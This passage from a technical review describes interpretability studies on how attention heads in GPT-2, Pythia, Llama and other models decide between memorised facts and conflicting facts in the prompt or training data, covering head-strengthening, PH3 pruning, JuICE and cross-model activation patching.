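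The edit helps in every row, by 29 to 44 points. GPT-2 small was more likely to repeat the false statement after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine", so it was evidently not treating the opening word as an instruction.

Phrasing the prompt as a question made a far bigger difference. With prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer 49.8% of the time before any edit. That is slightly more often than it did after the edit on the original format, though the two sets of prompts are not identical. The original prompt repeats the false sentence up to its last word, so the easiest continuation is to repeat that word. Dotsinski and colleagues suspected this from the start, and the result supports their suspicion.

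With the edit as well, the share for questions rose to 94%. This figure is misleading because it leaves out the 1,403 questions, out of 4,329, for which the edit made the model give some third answer. Lowering the score of the context answer ("Google") does not guarantee that the memorised answer ("Apple") has the next highest score. Across all the questions, context answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but memorised answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, or from 50% to 64%.

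The edit did much less in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model about the same size as Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favoured the context answer, while support for the memorised answer was spread over many heads. They tried switching off the head that favoured the context answer, and separately multiplying the attention weights of the two most helpful heads by 5. Both raised memorised answers only from 15% to 22%.

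It is unclear whether Llama lacks specialised heads or the search missed them. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain. They selected heads by direct effect, which misses any head that works through later layers. The result therefore shows that this procedure failed on a newer model, but it is weaker evidence about how the model is organised.

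### Larger multipliers and random heads

In the second reproduction, Campregher and colleagues varied α and the form of the sentences. Some of their prompts worded the false statement as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and then continued with "iPhone was developed by", so the model could no longer simply repeat a sentence. The table gives the number of memorised answers from GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts.

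| False statement | Sentence to complete | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider" | plain | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

The number of memorised answers rises steadily in every row up to α = 5, which is good evidence that these two attention weights influence the answer. But the best multiplier depends on the wording. When the two sentences match, copying is stronger and α = 10 works best. When they differ, raising α from 5 to 10 reduces the number of memorised answers by more than 2,000. At α = 100 the model almost never gives the memorised answer, because its outputs have degenerated into other tokens.

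Campregher and colleagues tested whether any edit of this size might disturb the model enough to stop it copying. They applied the same multipliers to randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small, using four random draws. For α up to 10, the model still mostly gave the context answer. Above 10, it sometimes gave neither answer. The gains at moderate strength therefore depend on choosing heads 10.7 and 11.10, while the collapse at high strength looks like general damage.

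### Answers already contained in the question

Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the 10,000 original GPT-2 prompts by subject with an automatic classifier, and more than half fell into two categories, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics". Nearly all the prompts in those categories are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007".

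This means a correct answer may not come from recall. If the prompt falsely attributes the Honda Aviator to another company and the edit lowers that company's score, the model can answer correctly by copying "Honda" from the product's name. After the edit, the model gave the correct answer more often than the context answer in the two large categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but in every other category it still gave the context answer most of the time.

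Campregher and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the prompts according to whether the subject contained the true answer. In the GPT-2 set, 62% did. With α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts. On the rest, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Most of the reported gain in GPT-2 small therefore came from prompts where the model could have copied the true answer.

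Pythia-6.9B looks better on this test. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, perhaps because a larger model has memorised more facts that the wording doesn't reveal. On the remaining 71%, the edit raised the share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%. This gain of about 10 points is real, since the model couldn't have copied the answer from the prompt, but it is about half the 20 points reported for the full set.

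The leaked answers may also explain another original finding. Ortu and colleagues read the early layers with the logit lens and found the memorised answer most strongly at the subject's position, which they took to be where the model retrieves the fact. Dotsinski and colleagues saw the same pattern for vehicles but not for "Arts and Entertainment", where a typical prompt asks for a celebrity's citizenship and the name doesn't contain the answer. They didn't see it in Pythia-6.9B either.

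They also tried the GPT-2 edit on MQuAKE, a dataset with more questions about arts, sport and government. The effect was weaker still in most categories, and under "People and Society" the number of context answers went up. But GPT-2 small had memorised so few of these facts that only 228 prompts were left after filtering, so the category results are based on very few prompts. In "Computers and Electronics", for example, memorised answers rose from 2 to 8 out of 9.

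Choosing heads by their average effect over such a mixed set can miss important ones. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B favoured the context answer when the answer was a place and the memorised answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was almost zero, so the original search would have missed it.

### True statements in the prompt

On prompts that always contain a false statement, a head that suppresses falsehoods and a head that suppresses copying have the same effect. To tell them apart, Campregher and colleagues made the statement true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make little difference here if they lower the scores of words that conflict with the model's knowledge, but it should lower the score of "Apple" if they lower the scores of words the model is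 about to copy.

On "Apple", the share of correct answers fell steadily in both models as α increased. GPT-2 small dropped below 90% at α = 5, the multiplier that had worked well on false statements, and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and when it was wrong it mostly continued with "the" or "also".

At α = 5, GPT-2 small lost far fewer correct answers on true statements than it gained on false ones. The heads could be at least partly selective, but a larger starting lead for the correct answer on true statements would explain the difference more simply. When the prompt says "Apple", copying and memory both support that answer, so it can lose more of its lead before another token overtakes it. It would be better to compare how far the edit lowers the logit of "Apple" in one prompt and of "Google" in the other. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation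 for the lost answers, since strengthening random heads by the same amounts did little, although that check used only false statements.

In a third reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main results on GPT-2, and got further gains by strengthening several heads together while suppressing the heads that copy. They reached a different conclusion about the memory-favouring heads, which they describe as regulators that penalise copying false statements and reward copying true ones. If so, strengthening these heads should not hurt performance when the prompt states the truth, yet Campregher and colleagues found that it did. Copy suppression predicts this drop without requiring the heads to distinguish true from false.

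The heads influence which answer the model gives, at least in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but strengthening them is a poor defence against false statements planted in a prompt. The same edit also makes the model less likely to repeat correct statements, so someone would first have to know which prompts contain a falsehood.

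## Pruning heads and running the model twice

Yu and colleagues edited one attention head at a time, and Ortu and colleagues edited two or three. Jin, Cao and colleagues switched off dozens at once with PH3, the method in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). PH3 scores every head in a model by how much the head helps or hurts one of the two answers, then sets the outputs of the most harmful few per cent to zero. A year later, Li and colleagues objected that a head can favour the memorised answer on one prompt and the context answer on another, and that removing many heads together can undo the benefit of removing a few. They designed their own method, JuICE, to address these problems.

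### Where the two answers meet

Jin and colleagues used prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and kept only countries whose capital the model could name when the prompt left out the false statement. To find where the conflict arises, they stopped the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, across about nine neighbouring layers.

In GPT-2 XL, the last token first depended on the question, using the words about capitals in the early and middle layers and then the country's name. In later layers it depended on the false statement. When the model was about to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" in that statement made "Paris" more probable, while blocking "France" made it less probable. Jin and colleagues concluded that some late heads use the country's name to bring in the memorised answer, while others copy the answer from the context.

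They also tried prompts that stated the true capital and then a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but the blocking experiment suggested that it was copying "Paris" from the true statement instead of recalling it. The model can give the answer it memorized without recalling it, which was also the problem with product names like "Honda Aviator".

### Path patching

Jin and colleagues first scored heads with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output. These scores mix a head's own contribution with the influence of other heads, so for PH3 they switched to path patching. To score one head's support for the context answer, they ran the model three times:

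1. They ran it on the original prompt and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran it on a copy of the prompt with a placeholder token instead of "Rome", and saved the outputs again.
3. They ran it on the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from the first run, except for the head being scored. That head got its output from the second run.

Unlike ordinary activation patching, this keeps later heads from reacting to the replacement, although the MLP layers can still react. The score is the amount by which the replacement reduces the context answer's lead, averaged over prompts:

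S<sub>c</sub> = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)]<sub>run 1</sub> − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)]<sub>run 3</sub>.

If the lead falls from 0.30 to 0.22, the head scores 0.08, which means it was raising the lead of "Rome". A negative score means the head was lowering that lead. The memory score S<sub>m</sub> uses the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" instead. For this score, the placeholder replaces "France" in both sentences, and "Rome" stays.

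To favour the context answer, PH3 removes the heads with the most negative S<sub>c</sub>, which should mostly be heads that bring in "Paris". To favour the memorised answer, it removes those with the most negative S<sub>m</sub>. Jin and colleagues used 200 development prompts to decide whether to remove 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 15% of the heads. Removing 5%, or 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

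### Eight models and four kinds of question

They tested PH3 on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two sizes each of OPT, Pythia and Llama 2. On capitals, it raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. When used to favour the context instead, it raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The paper's headline gains of 44.0% and 38.5% are the percentage-point differences between these figures. The shares are out of all answers, including those that match neither fact.

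Jin and colleagues measured these gains on the same dataset they used to score the heads. They then tested the same scores on three other kinds of question. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Question | Memorised answers when favouring memory | Context answers when favouring context |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 50% → 94% | 50% → 89% |
| Official language | 27% → 71% | 73% → 87% |
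| Country of a city | 37% → 55% | 62% → 88% |
| Continent of a country | 28% → 55% | 72% → 79% |

The edit towards memory worked as well for languages as for capitals, but less well for the other two. The smaller gains towards context are partly due to higher starting rates. Pruning also failed badly in some individual models. Pruning Llama 2 13B to favour memory on continents cut context answers from 93% to 45% but raised memorised answers only from 6% to 12%, so more than 40% of its answers matched neither. In OPT-1.3B, pruning meant to favour context answers on continents reduced them from 81% to 44%.

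Jin and colleagues concluded that they had found universal memory heads and context heads. But all four datasets are about geography, so their results can't rule out the specialisation that Yu and colleagues suspected in head 15.7.

The results also varied by model when GPT-3.5 rewrote the false statements about capitals as short documents. Pruning raised the share of context answers from 53% to 91% in GPT-2 XL and from 4% to 73% in Llama 2 7B, but lowered it from 35% to 33% in Pythia-12B.

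On questions about capital cities, a plain instruction to ignore the context usually made models give the memorised answer less often. The share of memorised answers fell from 59% to 12.5% in GPT-2 XL and from 61% to 0.4% in Llama 2 13B. Instructions to follow the context worked much better, and adding one to PH3 raised Pythia-12B's share of context answers from 76% to 98%.

Jin and colleagues also gave three models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They report an average gain of 6.2 points in recall, a measure of whether the output contains the correct answer. That figure matches the result for pruning combined with an instruction to use the passages. Pruning 3% of heads alone gained 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gained 2.4. Pruning 5% of heads gained only 2.6, which suggests that the extra heads were useful. They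 acknowledge that they didn't measure how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

### One head, both answers

To test whether heads have fixed roles, Li and colleagues built a dataset called ParaConflict. It has about 200 facts each on capitals, official languages and company founders, and about 500 each on athletes' sports, book authors and company headquarters. Each fact comes in three versions: a clean prompt with no false statement, a prompt with one false sentence, and a prompt with a fluent false passage. For France, the passage says that the capital is Beijing and praises the city's culture and landmarks.

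They tested a 26-layer Gemma model on capitals it had memorised. They set the attention output, the MLP output or both to zero in one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the memorised answer. Almost all removals lowered this probability on clean prompts, and almost all raised it when the prompt contained the passage. The results were mixed with the single false sentence. Removing any one of six attention layers, or one particular MLP layer, raised the probability in all three versions of the prompt.

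Part of this pattern comes from the starting probabilities. On clean prompts the memorised answer had little room to rise, and with the passage it started at 0.03, so it had little room to fall. The results for single heads are better evidence. The table shows the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues removed each of four heads.

| Head removed | Context, one sentence | Context, passage | Memorised, one sentence | Memorised, passage |
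|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15.6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

When the prompt contains one false sentence, all four heads act as memory heads, because removing them makes the context answer more probable. Li and colleagues called them context heads in the preprint and corrected the label in the published version. When the prompt contains the passage, heads 9.3 and 13.5 act as context heads instead.

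A head's net effect depends on the prompt, so a list of heads to remove for one prompt may be wrong for another. It is less clear whether the heads themselves behave differently. Later layers' outputs could change after each removal, so head 9.3 could write much the same thing on both prompts and still have opposite effects on the final answer. Path patching on both prompts would help separate changes in the head's own output from changes in how later layers respond.

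Besides changing how persuasive the false claim is, the passage also repeats the false capital three times, makes the prompt much longer and adds a question. Length alone can affect the answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate of context answers rose from 29% to 93%. Other model families reacted inconsistently, and in some the rate fell.

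How often Llama 2 7B gave the true capital depended heavily on the kind of passage. It did so on 95.5% of Jin and colleagues' prompts with rewritten documents, but on none of the ParaConflict prompts with passages. A likely reason is that the ParaConflict prompts end by repeating the opening words of the false statement, so the model can copy the next word, as GPT-2 small did with "iPhone was developed by".

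### Removing ten heads instead of three

Li and colleagues' second objection was that the gains from removing individual heads don't accumulate when several are removed together. On part of the capitals data, they found heads that, when removed one at a time, made the memorised answer more probable despite the false passage. They then removed the best of these together and tested on the remaining prompts. The average probability of the memorised answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but was only 0.14 with ten.

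Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers scored it. PH3 can run into this problem because path patching holds the other heads fixed while scoring each one, but those heads can change once PH3 removes a group. General damage from removing more heads could also contribute to the drop between three and ten heads.

### Saving the outputs first

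JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", has two stages. The first chooses heads, using four examples that each appear in all three versions:

1. For each head, add a positive or negative multiple of its output to itself, and record how much the wanted answer's probability changes.
2. Discard any head whose score is negative on any of the three versions. Positive and negative multiples have separate scores and separate lists.
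3. Add up each remaining head's scores and keep the top 5 heads on each list for smaller models, or the top 10 for larger ones.

The second stage runs the model on the prompt without any edit and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. It then runs the model again and adds a multiple of each saved output to that head's new output. The multipliers are tuned on a validation set and range from 0 to 5 for the first list and from −3 to 0 for the second. The method therefore needs more labelled prompts than the four used to choose the heads.

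Let H be a head's saved output, H′ its output in the second run before its own edit, and β the multiplier. Then the head's edited output is

H′ + βH in JuICE, and H′ + βH′ in an ordinary single run.

At the earliest edited layer, H and H′ are equal and the methods do the same thing. In later layers, earlier edits may have changed H′, but they can't change βH. With β = −1, a single run sets the head's output to zero, whereas JuICE leaves H′ − H, the change that the earlier edits caused. Suppose a head normally favours "Rome" but switches to "Paris" once an earlier head is removed. A single run removes the new support for "Paris", while JuICE keeps it and also subtracts the head's original support for "Rome".

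### A two-head model

Li and colleagues worked this out in a small theoretical transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. It can do two tasks, and the input for both ends with the same question token. In the recall task, the input contains a subject such as "France", and the model must give the stored answer. In the copying task, the question token has already appeared once, and the model must repeat whatever followed it, such as "Rome".

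The first head gives each position a record of the preceding token, which lets the second head find the word after the earlier question token. The second head can attend to that word and copy it, or attend to "France" and supply "Paris". If the prompt has T tokens and allows both, the logits are approximately

Rome: C<sub>3</sub>e<sup>C<sub>1</sub></sup> / Z and Paris: C<sub>4</sub>e<sup>C<sub>2</sub></sup> / Z, with Z = e<sup>C<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>C<sub>2</sub></sup> + T − 2.

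C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the head attends to "Rome" and "France", while C<sub>3</sub> and C<sub>4</sub> set how strongly it writes each answer. The same head therefore supports both answers and favors the one with the larger numerator.

In an invented example, e<sup>C<sub>1</sub></sup> = 20, e<sup>C<sub>2</sub></sup> = 3, C<sub>3</sub> = C<sub>4</sub> = 10 and T = 9, so Z is 30. Without the first head, the second can no longer pick out "Rome", so its attention strength on "Rome" drops from 20 to 1 and Z becomes 11.

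| Edit | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Both heads set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Both saved outputs subtracted (JuICE, β = −1) | 1.7 | −5.8 |
| Only the first head set to zero | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Setting both heads to zero leaves the model with no clear answer, while JuICE makes it answer "Paris". Li and colleagues prove that this holds whenever copying strongly dominates in the unedited model. But removing only the first head would also work here, as the last row shows. The second run compensates for removing one head too many, which a better choice of heads could sometimes avoid.

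The theory also shows that ordinary training can produce a second head of this kind. For that proof, Li and colleagues assume that the first layer already works perfectly, that the vectors for different tokens are exactly orthogonal, and that each fact appears only once in training. They also ignore token positions and leave out the softmax in attention. Their setup creates part of the conflict, because both tasks end with the same token and, without MLP layers, the attention head has to store the facts itself. The proofs establish that one head could contribute to both answers, but not that Gemma's head 9.3 works this way.

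### Favouring memory

Li and colleagues tested JuICE on six models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six of the eleven datasets come from ParaConflict, one for each of its subjects, and on these the goal was to make the model state the true answer. They chose heads using only the data on capital cities. For comparison, they ran PH3 with 200 examples and a version of JuICE that runs the model once but chooses heads the same way as the full method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six subjects and six models.

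| Method | Clean prompt | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73 | 21 | 0.4 |
| PH3 | 70 | 63 | 40 |
| JuICE, single run | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| JuICE | 76 | 74 | 70 |

With the passage, JuICE leads PH3 by 30 points, and the second run accounts for about 11 of them. The other 19 come from differences in how the two methods choose and scale heads. JuICE uses false passages to choose heads, whereas Jin and colleagues designed PH3 around single false sentences, so the comparison isn't purely between pruning and running the model twice. With the passage, the second run added 21 points in Gemma and 3 in OLMo.

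PH3 was more competitive in tests with one false sentence, matching JuICE in Llama 2 7B at 82% each and slightly beating it in OLMo. Li and colleagues say PH3 transfers largely to closely related subjects. This is consistent with the results in Gemma, where pruning cut accuracy on clean questions about book authors from 73% to 33%, but not with those in Llama 2 7B, where pruning heads chosen on capitals raised accuracy from 9% to 87% for athletes' sports and from 1% to 74% for company headquarters.

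Li and colleagues also suggest that JuICE improves factual accuracy even without a conflict, because scores on clean prompts rose slightly. Much of that rise comes from questions about book authors, where StableLM 2's clean score was 6% unedited and 56% with JuICE. With PH3, the model scored only 5% on the clean questions but 70.5% when the prompt contained a false author. So StableLM 2 had already stored most of the authors' names, but the clean wording rarely got it to produce one. A false author in the prompt at least indicates that the answer should be a person. JuICE may therefore have changed what kind of word the model produced next rather than how well it recalled the fact.

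### Favouring the context

In the other five datasets, the correct answer is the one that follows the prompt. NQ-Swap pairs questions with passages in which the original answer has been replaced with a substitute. The other four come from MemoTrap, which includes tasks such as ending a proverb with a specified wrong word. Averaged over these datasets, JuICE raised accuracy from 45% to 66% in Gemma, from 35% to 67% in Llama 2 7B and from 43% to 67% in Llama 3 8B, but by only 4 points in Phi-2. Over all six models, average accuracy was 42% without an edit, 53% with PH3 and 60% with JuICE. With a single run instead of two, JuICE averaged 50%, which is lower than PH3.

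The largest gains in the two Llama models and Gemma were on proverb endings, the task Li and colleagues used to choose the heads. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 24.5% to 75% on that task, but only from 18.5% to 35% on NQ-Swap, which is closer to answering questions from retrieved documents. Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the passage's effect on the model's output probabilities, did better than JuICE on NQ-Swap in three of the six models. In StableLM 2, it scored 37%, compared with 13% for JuICE.

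### Other wordings and the cost of a second run

In Gemma, JuICE performed about equally well when Li and colleagues used anywhere from one to ten examples to choose the heads. They also tested it on randomly chosen paraphrases, such as sentences starting with "According to the textbook", and describe it as highly robust to them. It still worked far better than no edit, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 84% to 71% with one false sentence and from 85% to 71% with the passage.

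ParaConflict has no prompts that state the true answer, so these tests don't show whether pushing Llama 3 towards memory would also make it reject correct information. Strengthening two heads in GPT-2 small had that effect.

Li and colleagues say that saving the first run's outputs may slightly slow the model and use more memory. The slowdown seems likely to be more than slight for the prompt itself, because the model has to process it twice. They present JuICE mainly as a test of their explanation and don't recommend it where efficiency is critical. The method needs only a desired answer to score heads against, and Pham and colleagues later applied it to conflicts between two facts learned in training.

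## Choosing between two facts learned in training

Most of the edits so far worked by strengthening or weakening the copying of an answer from the prompt. In an intra-memory conflict, the model learned both answers in training, so the prompt has no answer to copy. Pham and colleagues tried to steer which answer the model gives in four small models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Two records of one person

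Pham and colleagues introduced the contradictions by training each model further on invented biographies. The design follows *Formality is Favored* (2024), which used fictional people so that the biographies could not conflict with anything a model had already learned. In that study, two conflicting records of a person differed in every detail, whereas Pham and colleagues changed only the university or the employer.

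Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o make up names and kept 2,000 that did not appear in an open copy of GPT-2's training text. Each person's biography gives a birth date, a birthplace, a university and an employer. The last three came from small pools of random-letter names, including 25 universities and 32 companies. Every name in the pools starts with a different token, so the model's next token shows which answer it is giving. For 1,000 of the people, they added a second biography that contradicts the first, while the other 1,000 have only one.

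Niels Cavalli is one of the people with two biographies. Both give the same birth date, birthplace and employer, but he attends the University of Ukopnwm in the main one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the contradicting one. His major also changes, from economics to finance, because Pham and colleagues treat university and major as one attribute. The test prompt is the text the two biographies share, which ends "Their journey into academia led them to University of". The next token should be "Uk" or "Oh".

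Pham and colleagues trained each model on all 3,000 biographies for 20 or 40 passes. They also trained a second copy of each starting model, the clean twin, on only the 2,000 main biographies, in which Niels's university is always Ukopnwm.

The researchers tested all 1,000 contradictory cases in five wordings to check that the conflicted models had learned both answers. On average, each conflicted model gave the two answers almost equal probability, from about 34% each in OPT-2.7B to 43% and 41% in GPT-2 XL. The clean twins gave the main answer a probability of 60% to 66%. Each answer was among the conflicted model's top two choices in 74% to 89% of runs.

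Rewording the prompt often switched the answer. Each of the two answers came first under at least one of the five wordings for 49% of people in GPT-2 XL, and for 65% to 69% in the other three models. For everyone else, at least one answer never came first, so the check is good evidence that both answers are in the weights but weaker evidence that the model would state either one in normal use. The five wordings were also the templates of the training biographies, which makes recall easier than with unfamiliar text.

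On the test prompts, GPT-2 XL favoured one answer over the other by an average of 27 percentage points. The two answers' averages were still nearly equal because which answer it favoured varied from person to person. An edit therefore has to overturn a clear preference in many cases.

### Finding an activation to copy

Suppose a model trained on conflicting facts about Niels completes a prompt about him with "Oh", but the experimenter wants "Uk". Ordinary patching needs a second run whose activations favour "Uk". Such a run may be hard to find, because any prompt about Niels may retrieve both facts, and a prompt about someone absent from the training data retrieves none.

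Pham and colleagues first tried using activations from another person's biography. They chose someone with a single biography who had also attended Ukopnwm, ran the model on that biography up to "University of", and saved the activations at the last token. They then inserted one of these activations into the component it came from while the model processed the prompt about Niels. The activation encodes the right university, but it also contains whatever the model computes about the other person.

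The clean twin avoids this problem because both models can process the same prompt about Niels. The experimenter copies an activation from the twin into the conflicted model. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They used it to study why two versions of Llama 7B trained on arithmetic remembered which object was in which box better than the original did (82% correct against 66%). Copying activations from the trained versions into the original improved its answers, which would not have worked if the models represented the boxes in incompatible ways.

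Twins also need compatible representations. Pham and colleagues compared the outputs of each pair for people whose records were the same in both training sets. The two models' top choices always agreed in three of the pairs but only 85.6% of the time in GPT-2 XL, so its twin results are less trustworthy. Agreement between outputs is only indirect evidence about activations. The researchers also trained replacement twins for GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B whose training included the invented universities and companies as often as the conflicted models' training did. The results barely changed, so unequal exposure to those names does not explain them.

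### The last few layers

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer of GPT-2 XL raised the probability of the two answers. The largest increases came in layers 21 to 47, the second half of the network, and the attention heads contributed more than the MLP layers.

Patching the full attention output of one layer at a time worked best even later in the network, at one of the last few layers in all four models. In GPT-2 XL, layers 43 and 44 had the largest effects. At layer 44, patching in an activation from someone who attended Niels's main university raised that answer's average lead from 1.7 points to 7.3, while one from someone at the contradicting university turned the lead into a deficit of 3.8 points. These shifts are almost the same size, so neither answer was easier to promote at this layer. But the average gap between the two answers, whichever was ahead,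 stayed at about 28 points, so patching one layer can shift the average lead without often changing which answer is ahead.

Pham and colleagues then took only the prompts on which a conflicted model gave the contradicting answer, about half of the total, and measured how often a patch switched it to the main answer. Patching the best single layer with activations from the clean twin switched 21% of these answers in GPT-2 XL and 59% to 67% in the other three models.

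Patching in activations from another person's biography worked about as well as using the twin's. It flipped 73% of answers in Llama 3.2 1B, against 62% for the twin, and the two methods differed by no more than about four points in OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. This is surprising if the twin supplies a cleaner version of the model's memory of Niels. A simple explanation is that activations this late in the network mostly carry the answer itself, so it matters little whose biography they came from. If so, a successful patch shows that a late layer can deliver "Uk" to the output, but is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at "Oh".

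### Real people and places

For facts about real things, Pham and colleagues turned to DynamicQA, a dataset that Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) built from Wikidata and Wikipedia. It contains three kinds of fact:

- 2,500 static facts, whose Wikidata entries show no edits
- 2,495 temporal facts, whose entries editors have changed, up to 23 times
- 694 disputable facts, from articles on controversial subjects where editors kept undoing each other's wording

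For static and temporal facts, a program chooses a rival answer that is similar to the true one but may never have been correct. For disputable facts, the two answers are the rival wordings from the edit history.

Marjanović and colleagues created the dataset to test whether facts with several versions in the training data are easier to override from the prompt, and found that they are harder to override. Llama 2 7B switched to the answer in a supplied passage on 78% of static items but only 61% of temporal ones, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B showed similar gaps. The number of edits predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity, though both relationships were weak. Edit counts are only a stand-in for what the training text contained, so the link to conflicts in memory is plausible but indirect.

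Pham and colleagues also added contradictions to these facts by fine-tuning, so their real-world test has real subjects but artificial conflicts. Patching from the twin was less effective here. Patching at the best layer flipped 14% of answers in GPT-2 XL, 27% in Qwen3-4B, 30% in OPT-2.7B and 43% in Llama 3.2 1B. They could not use ordinary patching because nobody could be sure which other facts in the dataset were free of conflict.

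One likely reason for the lower rates is that the models had already learned about these subjects in their original training. Fine-tuning on one answer doesn't erase the others, so the twin may still contain them. The best layer also varied with the kind of fact. In Qwen3-4B, layer 35 was best for invented people but flipped only 15% of answers about real subjects, for which layer 33 was best. Apart from that 15%, the rates are for whichever layer turned out to work best, so somebody choosing a layer in advance should expect slightly lower rates.

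### Thirty heads at a time

Each layer has 25 or 32 attention heads, and they do different things. Pham and colleagues next selected heads individually, by their direct effect on the logits. For each prompt they made two lists, the 30 heads that contributed most to "Uk" and the 30 that contributed most to "Oh". They tested four edits:

- **Ablation** set the heads on the "Oh" list to zero.
- **Ordinary patching** replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from another person's prompt.
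- **Twin patching** replaced them with outputs from the clean twin.
- **JuICE**, which saves head outputs in a first run and adds multiples of them in a second, amplified the heads on the "Uk" list by a factor of 5.

The table gives the percentage of answers flipped for the twin patches and JuICE.

| Model | One layer, twin: invented | One layer, twin: real | 30 heads, twin: invented | 30 heads, twin: real | 30 heads, JuICE: invented | 30 heads, JuICE: real |
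|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 68.1 | 47.8 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 97.8 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Patching thirty chosen heads worked better than patching a whole layer in every case, even though one layer contains about that many heads. The advantage seems to come from drawing on several layers at once. When Pham and colleagues patched only the five best heads within a single layer, the rates were lower than for the full layer. In Llama 3.2 1B with the twin, the rate fell from 62% to 45%. They acknowledge that they didn't separate the benefit of choosing heads individually from that of combining layers.

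GPT-2 XL improved the most, and its poor result with a single layer may be largely due to its size. It has 1,200 heads, compared with 512 in Llama 3.2 1B, so any one layer is a smaller share of the network. When Pham and colleagues patched a growing share of each model's heads from the twin, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B improved steeply until about 5% and then levelled off. OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 2%. On real facts, randomly chosen heads did worse than selected ones in all four models.

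JuICE's high rates on invented facts should be read more cautiously, because Pham and colleagues chose the heads in a way that makes success likely. For each prompt, they looked up which heads were already pushing towards "Uk", then made those heads push harder. This requires knowing the wanted answer for every prompt. Li and colleagues reused one set of heads on new questions, so their results with JuICE aren't comparable with these. JuICE's results on real subjects are more informative, because even with heads picked for each prompt, it left between 22% and 52% of the answers unflipped.

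### Heads that support both answers

A head can be high on both lists, as it might be if it raises the scores of university names in general. Each extra copy of its output then changes Uk's lead only by the difference between its two contributions. In a hypothetical case, a head that adds 0.4 to "Uk" and nothing to "Oh" increases the lead by 0.4 per copy, while one that adds 0.4 to "Uk" and 0.5 to "Oh" reduces it by 0.1, even though it is among the heads that raise the score of "Uk" most. Similarly, ablating a head that supports both answers also weakens the one the experimenter wants.

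Pham and colleagues dropped the heads that contributed strongly to both facts, which left an average of 7 to 14 heads out of 30 for invented people and 5 to 11 for real subjects. On invented facts, ablation improved from 48% to 99% in OPT-2.7B and by about 40 points in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. JuICE also improved, reaching 97% to 99.8% across the four models.

The smaller set of heads gave mixed results on real facts. JuICE rose from 68% to 87% in OPT-2.7B, from 57% to 73% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 56% in Qwen3-4B, and stayed at 78% in GPT-2 XL. Ablation got worse in all four models, though only slightly in some. Twin patching fell by 8 to 20 points, to 15% in Qwen3-4B. Pham and colleagues suggest that patching needs many heads, including some that the filter removes, because it has to rebuild the signal for an answer, whereas amplification only has to strengthen a signal that is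 already there.

### One shared set, or a circuit for each fact?

Pham and colleagues looked for a fixed set of heads that a model uses to resolve conflicts in its memory, which would remove the need to choose new heads for every prompt. They collected the heads that were on the lists for at least half of all prompts, and patched only those from the twin.

| Model | Shared heads | Flipped, invented | Flipped, real |
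|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
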